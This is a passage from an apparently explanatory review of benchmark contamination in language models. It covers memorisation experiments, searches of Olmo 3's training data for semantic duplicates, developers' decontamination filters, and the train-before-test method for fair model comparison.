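Scores on small fresh sets are noisy. If a model gets about 80% right on two sets of roughly 1,200 questions, the gap between its scores has a standard error of 1.6 points. On a fresh set of 30 questions, the score alone has a standard error of more than 7 points. Even that may be too low, because Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula makes error bars too small when there are fewer than a few hundred questions.

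Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built GSM1k, a benchmark of 1,205 problems, and took unusual care to match its difficulty to that of GSM8k. People wrote the problems without help from a language model. They saw three GSM8k examples at a time and had to produce problems with a given number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem independently, and the team discarded those on which the answers differed. Finally, the team removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, since models tend to do worse with large numbers.

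They then checked the match between the two sets in three ways. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8k, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data dates from before GSM8k's publication, did about equally well on both sets.

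None of these checks is conclusive. Problems can look alike but differ in difficulty, and a test in which 14 people solved about four problems each was too small to reveal a slight difference. The old models are the most relevant check because they cannot have seen GSM8k, but they solve so few such problems that a difference in difficulty would hardly show.

The largest drop from GSM8k to GSM1k was 8 points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at nearly every size, while the GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. Some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation could explain only a small part of its score.

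Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the problems without having seen them. If so, leaked questions can inflate a weak model's score without changing a strong model's.

These results cover models from 2024 and earlier. The best of them already scored above 95% on GSM8k, so primary-school arithmetic leaves too little room to detect memorisation in newer models. The same comparison now needs harder problems, which makes it more difficult to find people of equal skill and to match the difficulty.

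### Defining contamination by performance

*ConStat* (2024) presents a test for contamination that doesn't require knowing what was in the training data. It defines a model as contaminated on a benchmark if the model does better there than its results on comparable tests would predict. The method uses other models' scores to work out which benchmark score normally goes with a given score on a comparison test. The estimated contamination is how far the tested model's benchmark score exceeds the expected one.

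This helps with unequal difficulty because if the comparison test is harder, the other models do worse on it too, and the prediction accounts for that. But if all the other models had memorised the same benchmark items, the prediction would be too high and the method would miss the shared contamination.

*ConStat* distinguishes three levels of contamination by the comparison test used. An excess over reworded versions of the same items is syntax-specific, an excess over new items of the same kind is sample-specific, and an excess over a different benchmark of the same skill is benchmark-specific. Syntax-specific contamination is closest to memorisation as defined here. Sample-specific contamination can also include near-duplicate matching. Benchmark-specific contamination can come from honest practice in the benchmark's format, which many people would not call contamination.

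The method detected very high contamination in Mistral-7b-v0.1 and Yi-34b, and high contamination in Llama-3-70b and the instruction-tuned Llama-2-70b. Zhang and colleagues used a different set of new test items and also found signs of overfitting in the Mistral and Yi families.

### Planting copies on purpose

With a finished model, an evaluator rarely knows for certain which items it saw. Schaeffer and colleagues removed this uncertainty by pretraining their own models, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters, on web text that contained anywhere from no copies to 3,162 copies of the whole MATH test set. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and today's largest models have hundreds of billions or more.)

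Adding up to ten copies of the test items to the training text made almost no difference to the score, but around 100 copies raised it nearly to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of all the training text, far more than an accidental leak would add.

Schaeffer and colleagues then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them. Models trained on up to 316 copies of the original problems got at most 0.04% of the changed ones right, no better than models that had never seen MATH, so the whole gain was memorisation. This result may not carry over to stronger models, because these had almost no mathematical ability for training on the copies to improve. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a more capable model on copies of half a benchmark, its accuracy rose on the other half too.

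Random sampling also exposed the memorised solutions. At temperature 0, a model always chooses its most probable next token, while at temperature 1 it samples from its full range of predictions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer, which were already low. Accuracy fell most on long solutions, because one wrong token can make the model depart from the memorised text. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

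In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) kept the copies of test items constant and changed the training objective. They planted 50 items from each of five benchmarks in the training data and held out another 950. A setting called α controlled how strongly training pushed the model towards confident predictions, from 0 (ordinary training) to 1. As α increased, accuracy on the planted items rose for all six models on all five benchmarks, by roughly 3 to 38 points over the full range, while accuracy on the held-out items hardly changed. The average rise on the planted items was about 10 points for the smallest model (82 million parameters) and 21 points for the largest (27 billion).

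So a model's score on seen items can rise a lot while its ability to answer new ones stays the same. But the experiment measures only the memorisation added beyond ordinary training, and each of the 50 planted items is worth 2 points. One supporting measurement is also puzzling, because raising α narrowed the gap between how well GPT-2 Small predicted planted text and unseen text, when memorising the planted text should widen it.

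### When a model forgets what it saw

A test item can be in the corpus and have no effect on the final score. Bordt and colleagues planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, and kept 10,000 questions out for comparison. They first used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio recommended by DeepMind's 2022 research on its Chinchilla model. At that ratio, a few copies had a large effect:

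| Parameters | Held-out questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Four copies had a noticeable effect here, while ten had almost no effect on the models trained on MATH. The format probably explains much of the difference. A model can get a multiple-choice question right by giving the correct option a slightly higher probability than the others, but for a MATH problem it has to write out a solution that may run to hundreds of tokens.

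The advantage shrank as the amount of training text grew, and modern developers train on much more text than the Chinchilla ratio. For the model with 124 million parameters, including a question 12 times in the training text gave an 18-point advantage at twice the Chinchilla amount. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, Bordt and colleagues could no longer detect any advantage. In another run, they placed all the copies early in training and then continued with fresh text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of text, even questions repeated 144 times gave no advantage.

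Forgetting continued only when the later training text was new. When the model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting levelled off and some of the advantage remained. Copies of questions spread evenly through training also had a stronger lasting effect than copies bunched near the end.

To test a larger model, Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo-7B and trained it four times on each question from four benchmarks. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then continued its normal training for 13% of the remaining schedule, and 87% of that gain disappeared. The difference from the model trained without the benchmark questions was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two.

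Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. After many steps, the share of an early update that survives in the parameters is the product of the factors

1 − (learning rate × weight decay)

over all the later steps. In the experiments, forgetting was always faster than this product implied, so Bordt and colleagues used it as a cautious estimate for models too expensive to retrain. It suggests that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10%. The second figure assumes a typical weight decay for Llama.

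Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh text weakened the effect of the copies. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test solutions for models trained on fewer than ten copies, but worsened them for models trained on more. Most models improved on problems with changed numbers. The more contaminated models were therefore learning some mathematics, but the loss of their memorised solutions had a larger effect on their test predictions. A lower test score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that a model is relying less on memory.

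Leaks can still do harm in today's large training runs. These experiments concern pretraining, after which a model has a lot of training left in which to forget. If it sees a copy near the end of training, few steps remain for forgetting, and the learning rate is usually low by then, so weight decay removes little of what it learned from the copy. Olmo 3's copies of ZebraLogic puzzles were in the data for its reinforcement learning stage, which came after all its pretraining.

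OpenAI found that frontier models could reproduce the original fixes for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, which shows that large models do retain some test material. Those fixes come from popular open-source projects, whose code probably appears in many places in a web crawl. Copies would then be spread throughout training, the pattern that left the strongest trace in Bordt and colleagues' experiments.

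## Finding equivalents of test items in the training data

The tests for memorisation rely on the wording or numbers of a test item, so they mostly miss semantic duplicates. Suppose a model was trained on the question about the town with 36,000 inhabitants, but not on the coat question that appears in the test. It gives the coat question's text no unusual probability, cannot fill in its missing words, and still answers correctly if an examiner changes the discount from 30% to 40%. To find out whether such training raised the score, an evaluator has to search the training data for equivalents of the test items, then compare models trained with and without them.

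### Early experiments with reworded questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model reword test questions until a search for shared n-grams no longer flagged them. They trained models on the reworded questions, then tested the models on the originals. The score of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8k. The score of a related code model, CodeLlama 13B, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a test of writing 164 short Python functions. A search for shared ten-word sequences found most verbatim copies of MMLU questions but none of the reworded ones.

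To catch reworded questions, Yang and colleagues used a program to pick out the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, then had GPT-4 judge whether any of them was the same question. In samples from three public collections of pretraining data, they found equivalents of between 8.5% and 18.9% of HumanEval's problems. They also found equivalents of test items in benchmarks' own training sets. For example, one problem in MATH's training set is to count the three-digit numbers divisible by 11, and one in its test set is to count the three-digit multiples of 11. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) reported, after a search by both wording and meaning, that public pretraining data contained solutions to a significant portion of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises.

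Yang and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of whole tests. With no held-out items, they could not tell from the scores whether the models had matched each question to its reworded version or had become better at that kind of question in general.

### Searching Olmo 3's data by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the two-step search to much more text and added the missing held-out items. They chose the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They searched all the data used to fine-tune its Instruct version: about 2 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 reinforcement learning prompts. Searching all the pretraining data would have cost too much, so they took a 1% sample that kept each source's share of the whole. That left about 350 million pieces of text to compare with each test item.

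An embedding model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, or vector, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts' vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Hardly any pairs below about 0.35 were semantic duplicates. Between 60% and 85% of pairs above 0.8 were duplicates, but the rest were only about similar things, so high similarity alone doesn't establish that two texts are equivalent.

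The language model Gemini 3 Flash compared each test item with the 100 closest training texts. It accepted a pair if both texts set the same task, or if the training text set a harder task whose solution would also solve the test item. It was supposed to reject a training text that covered only an easier part of the test item. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked the pairs Flash accepted.

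The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of items from CodeForces, a programming competition site (78% in an earlier version of the paper, from February 2026). When the judge checked only the closest text to each item, the shares were 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces. The closest texts to MuSR items had a similarity of only about 0.4, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates when they read them. ZebraLogic had few semantic duplicates, but Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained verbatim copies of at least 70% of the benchmark's larger puzzles.

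### How far to trust the 76%

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against pairs they had labelled by hand, about 20 of each kind, and ran it ten times on every pair. On CodeForces, it accepted all the pairs labelled equivalent and none of those labelled unrelated, but it missed 30% of the pairs in which the training problem was a harder version of the test problem. On MBPP, it missed about 17% of the harder versions and accepted 4.5% of the unrelated pairs.

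Since most of these errors are misses, Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as underestimates. However, even a low rate of false positives could inflate the figures, because a test item counts as contaminated if any one of its 100 candidates passes. If the judge wrongly accepted one unrelated pair in 200, 39% of clean items would have at least one false match. A check on about 20 unrelated pairs is too small to rule out such an error rate, although the second model presumably removed some of the mistakes. MBPP's figure is fairly reliable, because a single candidate was enough to flag 90% of its items. For CodeForces, the 28% figure is much better supported than the 76% figure.

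The breadth of the definition probably matters even more. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort the confirmed pairs by how the two texts were related:

| Training text compared with the test item | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
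| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Most of the CodeForces pairs are in the last row. Someone who has learned to solve one problem in such a pair knows the method for the other, but in competitive programming, recognising which method applies is often the hard part. The instructions for the final check on candidate pairs were also looser than the definition of a semantic duplicate, because a training problem counted if it gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, even if that was not enough to solve it. Under a stricter definition, the share of contaminated CodeForces items would be lower, but we can't calculate by how much from the pair counts.

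A different problem with MBPP is that many of its tasks are very easy. One asks for the volume of a sphere, and its match in the training data is a three-line function in another programming language. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) argue in *TRACER* that counting such trivial tasks overstates contamination, because they appear in any large collection of tutorials. Their detection method discards these tasks and sorts the remaining pairs into grades. Of the 540 pairs of programming tasks they labelled by hand, 25% were the same or nearly the same task, and another 24% shared only the underlying logic. The share counted as contaminated is therefore either a quarter or about half, depending on whether shared logic counts.

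Di and colleagues have a good point if the question is whether a test leaked. How the equivalent got into the data matters less for splitting a benchmark gain into memorisation, narrow training and real generalisation. A model trained on a thousand examples of picking out even numbers has the same advantage on that MBPP item whether the examples came from the benchmark or from a textbook.

### What developers' filters remove

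The Olmo team had tried to remove test items from its training data by searching for shared sequences of 13 tokens. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at what seven developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had disclosed about their filters. Every method the developers described compared strings of text, and those who gave a length for the shared sequences used 10 to 20 words or tokens. Google also mentioned a semantic filter in its report on Gemini 2.5 but gave no details.

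Most of those disclosures date from 2025 or earlier, and some developers have since gone further. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two models from Nvidia, describes a method much like that of Yang and colleagues, in which a similarity search finds possible matches and a language model then judges them. The developers compared their post-training data with 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples. These samples made up about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

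String matching remains in use, partly because it takes little enough computation to run on all the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searched all its training data for eight-word sequences from 208 benchmarks, and acknowledges that this will not find a paraphrased or translated item. *CalibForge* (2026), a paper about training models to work at a command line, replaced numbers and file paths with placeholders before comparing texts, so that a renumbered copy would still match. It also looked for structural similarities, such as training tasks that wrote their results to the same files as test tasks.

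A language model can only find equivalents among the pairs it is given. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items and found no contamination. The model used as a judge read 190 pairs, selected mainly by shared words. For GSM8k, it read 15 of about 2 million possible pairs. Contamination was unlikely in any case, since the training tasks were long professional jobs and GSM8k consists of primary-school maths problems. But the same procedure could easily miss an equivalent that shared few words with the test item.

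Developers also disagree about what they should remove. Zou and colleagues state that shared tools, knowledge or work patterns are not contamination. The filter in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) deliberately keeps prompts of the same type as the test prompts, and it removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a stricter method for developers who write both the training tasks and the test. A language model scores how similar the tasks are, and each group of near-duplicates goes entirely into training or entirely into the test.

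Even a filter that removed every equivalent of a test item would leave plenty of examples of the same kind of task, and a developer who removed those too might have little useful data left. So an evaluator needs to know how much training on equivalents of particular test items raises a score, and whether it helps only with those items.

### Training on half a benchmark

To answer this, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark. They chose which items to duplicate because comparing scores on test items with and without existing duplicates would be biased. Easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have duplicates, and the model would do better on those anyway.

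They ran the experiment on three benchmarks and made the duplicates differently for each. MuSR's murder mysteries come from logic trees, which set out facts such as each suspect's motive and opportunity. To duplicate a mystery, they had a language model write a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that did not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic's puzzles, they shuffled the clues, reworded the text or swapped categories, for example replacing colours with shapes. For MBPP, they produced reworded tasks and alternative Python solutions with a comment on every line. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked reasoning for the model being trained to imitate.

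Ranges in the table cover several kinds of duplicate or several sources of similar text. Scores marked "all" are for the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | 66.0% (all) | | 28.3% |
| | Verbatim copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
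| | Similar non-duplicates | 65.3–68.6% (all) | | 25.1–26.7% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC Challenge) | None | 36.9% (all) | | 50.1% |
| | Verbatim copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| | Similar non-duplicates | 22.9% (all) | | not given |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | 46.4% (all) | | 55.3% |
| | Verbatim copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
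| | Similar non-duplicates | 48.8% (all) | | 53.1% |

On MuSR, the model did just as well on stories whose equivalents it had never seen as on the others. It therefore seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery, probably by copying its teacher's method. The student taught by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR, reached about 87%. The student taught by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84%, reached about 82%.

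This makes the gain hard to classify. Its source was semantic duplicates, which makes it near-duplicate matching, but it covers every item of the same kind, which looks more like a narrow training gain. A useful further comparison would be to train on new MuSR stories built from unrelated logic trees. If that raised the score just as much, the gain would not depend on the original training stories being equivalents of test items.

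Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR result shallow generalisation because the gain did not carry over to TrueDetective, the detective-story test where the model scored near chance. That test may be too hard for a moderate improvement to show.

The results on ZebraLogic were almost the opposite. Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on the seen half by at most 2.3 points, and training with all three changes combined lowered it by about 9. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the changes moved both the puzzles and the worked reasoning too far from the original test. The flat score on the control, ARC Challenge, adds little evidence here, because its school science questions have little in common with logic grids and semantic duplicates produced hardly any gain that could have carried over.

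The ZebraLogic halves are also flawed because Olmo 3 Instruct had already trained on verbatim copies of about half the benchmark during reinforcement learning, so many of the "held-out" puzzles were not new to it. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage, which Spiesberger and colleagues attribute mainly to the copies. That is plausible, but the stage also trained the model on other problems, and nobody repeated it without the copies. MBPP has a milder version of this flaw, because Olmo 3's training data already contained equivalents of every MBPP item. MuSR is the only benchmark whose score before fine-tuning comes from a model that, as far as the search could tell, had seen no duplicates.

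Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the score on HumanEval, the control benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. If the two HumanEval scores are treated as independent, the gain is a little over two standard errors, so it probably isn't luck. The 7-point gain on the held-out half of MBPP is only about one and a half standard errors. Spiesberger and colleagues think their duplicates may have been varied enough to force the model to generalise. A simpler explanation is that both benchmarks test writing short Python functions, so training for one also helps with the other. Under either explanation, a gain that extends to the control benchmark isn't shallow generalisation as they define it. The results of training on verbatim copies of MBPP items looked much more like memorisation, with gains of 17 points on the seen half and 2 on the held-out half,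 and a 6-point drop on HumanEval.

### Why similar non-duplicates matter

Fine-tuning can raise a score even without duplicates, because the model may learn the expected answer format or become more familiar with the subject. To check for this, Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned models on texts from Olmo 3's data whose embeddings were close to those of the test items but that were not duplicates. The MuSR score stayed within 3 points of its starting value, MBPP rose by 2 points and ZebraLogic fell by 14.

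The comparison makes it unlikely that any fine-tuning on loosely related text would have produced the 20-point rise on MuSR. It is weaker evidence that the training items had to be equivalents of test items. The most similar texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to MuSR stories, and none was a murder mystery problem, so the comparison doesn't test whether ordinary practice with murder mysteries would have worked as well. MBPP allows a closer comparison because the corpus contains many short Python tasks. Similar tasks added 2 points there, against 7 to 9 for duplicates, but with roughly 200 items in each half, that difference is well within the noise.

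### An experiment at an estimated natural rate

In the experiments above, the models trained on almost nothing but duplicates. Real training data contains only small amounts of them, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another experiment with a proportion they considered realistic. They fine-tuned each of three base models (models that have not yet had any post-training) on 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's data. In a second version of the data, they replaced 500 of these examples with semantic duplicates of half the MuSR items, four for each item. A third version used verbatim copies instead. Each model went through its data ten times and then answered every question 20 times. The table gives the scores on the seen half and the held-out half. The clean models, which trained only on the ordinary examples, had seen neither half.

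| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With verbatim copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5% / 51.0% | 69.4% / 62.4% | 75.5% / 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4% / 59.0% | 73.6% / 68.9% | 99.2% / 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3% / 63.3% | 77.6% / 74.7% | 100.0% / 75.0% |

Compared with clean data, semantic duplicates raised scores by 13 to 17 points on seen items and by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points on held-out items. Between two thirds and three quarters of the benefit therefore extended to items with no duplicate in the data. Verbatim copies produced much more memorisation. Qwen3.5 trained on them answered every seen item correctly but only 75% of held-out items, which was about the same as its held-out score with semantic duplicates.

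There is good evidence that duplicates have some effect, because the results agree across three models and all the differences are statistically significant. It is much less certain how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

Spiesberger and colleagues extrapolated the dose of duplicates from another benchmark, MBPP. For a typical MBPP item, about 40% of the texts sampled from the closest 0.1% of the training data were semantic duplicates. This implies that about 0.04% of the training data, or 4 texts in every 10,000, were duplicates of that item. The team applied this rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates. With 4 duplicates for each of 125 items, duplicates made up 5% of the data.

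They call the rate conservative, but it could well be too high. If 4 in every 10,000 texts matched each of MBPP's 257 test items, about 10% of the training data would be MBPP equivalents, unless many texts matched several items. Elsewhere in the paper, they report tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP item among some 350 million texts, a rate more than a thousand times lower. That lower rate presumably counts only pairs that the judge examined, so the true rate is likely between the two. MBPP is also an extreme case. For CodeForces, they confirmed 1,150 pairs across 468 problems, or two or three per problem.

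Repetition increases the exposure further. With four duplicates and ten passes through the data, the model trained on an equivalent of each seen item 40 times. After five passes, the results varied much more between models. On held-out items, Qwen3.5 scored 12.6 points higher than its clean version, Qwen3 scored 5.2 points higher, and Olmo 3 scored 0.9 points lower.

Olmo 3's later advantage came partly from a decline in the clean model. Between the fifth and tenth passes, the clean model's score on the held-out half fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, while the contaminated model's rose from 56.5% to 62.4%. If the clean model had kept its earlier score, the gap would have been 5 points instead of 11.4. Spiesberger and colleagues describe one training run for each model and type of data. Their significance tests account for chance in which questions were in the test, but not for variation between training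 runs, and a swing of 6 points suggests that this variation can be large.

The base models also started unusually close to chance. Each MuSR mystery in these experiments has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and the models scored between 50% and 56% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the duplicates was in effect teaching them a task they could barely do. Scores on TrueDetective, again the control, were too close to chance to show whether the models had also become better at detective stories in general.

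### From an effect to a share of a gain

The experiments with half a benchmark measure how adding a known number of duplicates to a model's fine-tuning data changes its score. On MuSR, scores on held-out items rose by around 10 points with the smaller number of duplicates and around 20 with the larger. These results apply to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't justify subtracting 10 points from a frontier model's gain.

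To calculate a share, an evaluator would need to know how many more duplicates the new model's training data contained than the old model's. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the number of duplicates has probably grown, because training corpora are at least 10,000 times larger than in 2020 and developers now deliberately generate reworded text. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows how large the increase is. The search covers only one model, so it provides no comparison between generations.

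The effect per duplicate may also differ in a larger model. A strong model can solve many test items without practising on equivalents, so duplicates have less to add. The effect of duplicates seen early in pretraining may fade, as it did for the planted copies in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, while the effect of those in reinforcement learning data has less time to fade. However, Qwen3.5, the newest and largest of the three models, gained at least as much from the duplicates as the others.

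The obvious next step for a developer with full access to the data is to run the search on the training data of both models and retrain a smaller model without the duplicates it finds. That would measure the effect of duplicates on a real benchmark, at the rate at which they actually occur. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model, but they can reject the inference that near-duplicate matching contributed nothing because the developer's filter found few shared strings. In the MuSR experiments, most of the benefit was on items with no duplicate in the training data, so deleting every equivalent of the test items might not remove the advantage of practising for the test.

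## Giving every model the same practice before the test

A developer can delete every copy or equivalent of the test items from the training data and still prepare a model for the test. MMLU's questions have four options each, so the developer might add a hundred thousand other four-option questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task", which means choosing training data based on knowledge of the kind of test, without including the test items. Outsiders can't easily detect it because they have no particular text to search for.

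One proposal is to give every model the same practice on the task before comparing their scores. Later papers call this method train-before-test. If one model was ahead only because it had practised more, its lead should disappear.

### Why practising for a test is neither cheating nor general ability

Some developers openly train on the test task. Qwen 1.5's developers mixed instruction data into its pretraining text, and StableLM 2's rewrote some of its pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta worked less directly for Gemma and Llama 3, using benchmark results to choose between different mixtures of data. Mixtures with more text resembling the tests tend to score higher, so this method can have an effect even if nobody writes practice questions.

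None of this breaks the rule against training on the test set. Users often benefit too, because a model trained only to continue web pages is not very good at answering questions.

The gain can still be narrow. Small models tend to answer "A" whatever the question, so a model can know a fact and still answer incorrectly. Practice with multiple-choice questions can correct this and raise the MMLU score without teaching any of the subjects MMLU covers. The practice helps much less when someone asks the same question without answer options.

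Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to what happened after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone train that way rather than banning it. The remedy also revives a practice from the 2010s, when language researchers fine-tuned all the models they were comparing on the same training data for each benchmark. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, most of them switched to putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Those examples prepare a model much less than the hundreds of thousands of task examples that some newer models are trained on.

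### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the method on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe a past generation. The team compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after it, because developers began to report training on the test task around then. Moving the cutoff by two months made little difference.

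A newer model may score higher simply because its developer used more computation. To allow for this, the team fitted the following equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy.
- C is its pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, which the team estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and practically zero on GSM8K.
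- c_e is the level of log compute at which models begin to do better than guessing. Below it, the "max" term is zero.
- α is the rise in accuracy for each further unit of log compute.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others.
- θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- ε is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

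Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters but was trained on only 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²³. Their estimated compute is therefore similar, although Llama 2 70B is almost nine times the size of Llama 3 8B.

Before any practice, θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model for MMLU on about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K on about 600,000 maths problems. Each model went through the data three times. The fine-tuning took about 10,000 H100 GPU-hours, compared with 400 for the tests.

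Older models improved much more than newer ones, some of them rising from chance level by more than ten points. The gap shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, and on MMLU the older models were now very slightly ahead. The team also applied the practised models to five harder benchmarks without changing the practice data:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice (points) | Size of the gap after practice (points) |
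|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (harder, with ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The last two gaps remained statistically significant, possibly in part because the practice didn't match the test well. Most of the multiple-choice practice questions had four options, so the models had little practice in answering "G". When the team cut MMLU Pro to four options per question, the newer models' lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. An evaluator whose practice data doesn't match the test will therefore leave some of the narrow training gain in place and may mistake it for general ability.

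The half-point gap on GSM8K is also imprecise. In a second analysis of the same models, the newer models' remaining lead was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the real difference could plausibly be as large as about 6 points in either direction. On MMLU the standard error was only 0.9.

The results concern what developers got out of a given amount of compute, so they don't mean that models made no progress. Models trained with more compute still scored higher after practice, and compute predicted the MMLU scores better than it had before practice.

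### Two checks on the explanation

If extra practice explains the newer models' lead, giving it to older models should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a copy of each larger model from before November 2023 on the practice data for one pass. The copies beat the unpractised older models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the team gave both groups further practice, the gap between them fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

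For the other check, they changed the form of the questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use "cloze" scoring: the model sees a question without options, and its answer is whichever completion it considers most probable. MMLU lists the options and asks for a letter. The team rewrote ARC and HellaSwag in MMLU's style and measured the gap between newer and older models again:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after practice |
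|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models had a clear lead only when they had to choose a letter. Switching MMLU from letter choice to cloze scoring reduced their lead to 0.8 points. This is strong evidence that they had become better at multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

It is also evidence against memorisation as the main cause. A model that had memorised the answers to ARC should have an advantage in the cloze version too. But the check measures averages over many models, and some individual models may well have memorised test items.

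### Do benchmarks agree after practice?

Different benchmarks often rank the same models differently, even when they test similar skills. One possible reason is that the models have had unequal practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, and compared the rankings before and after.

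They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For every possible pair of models, one checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

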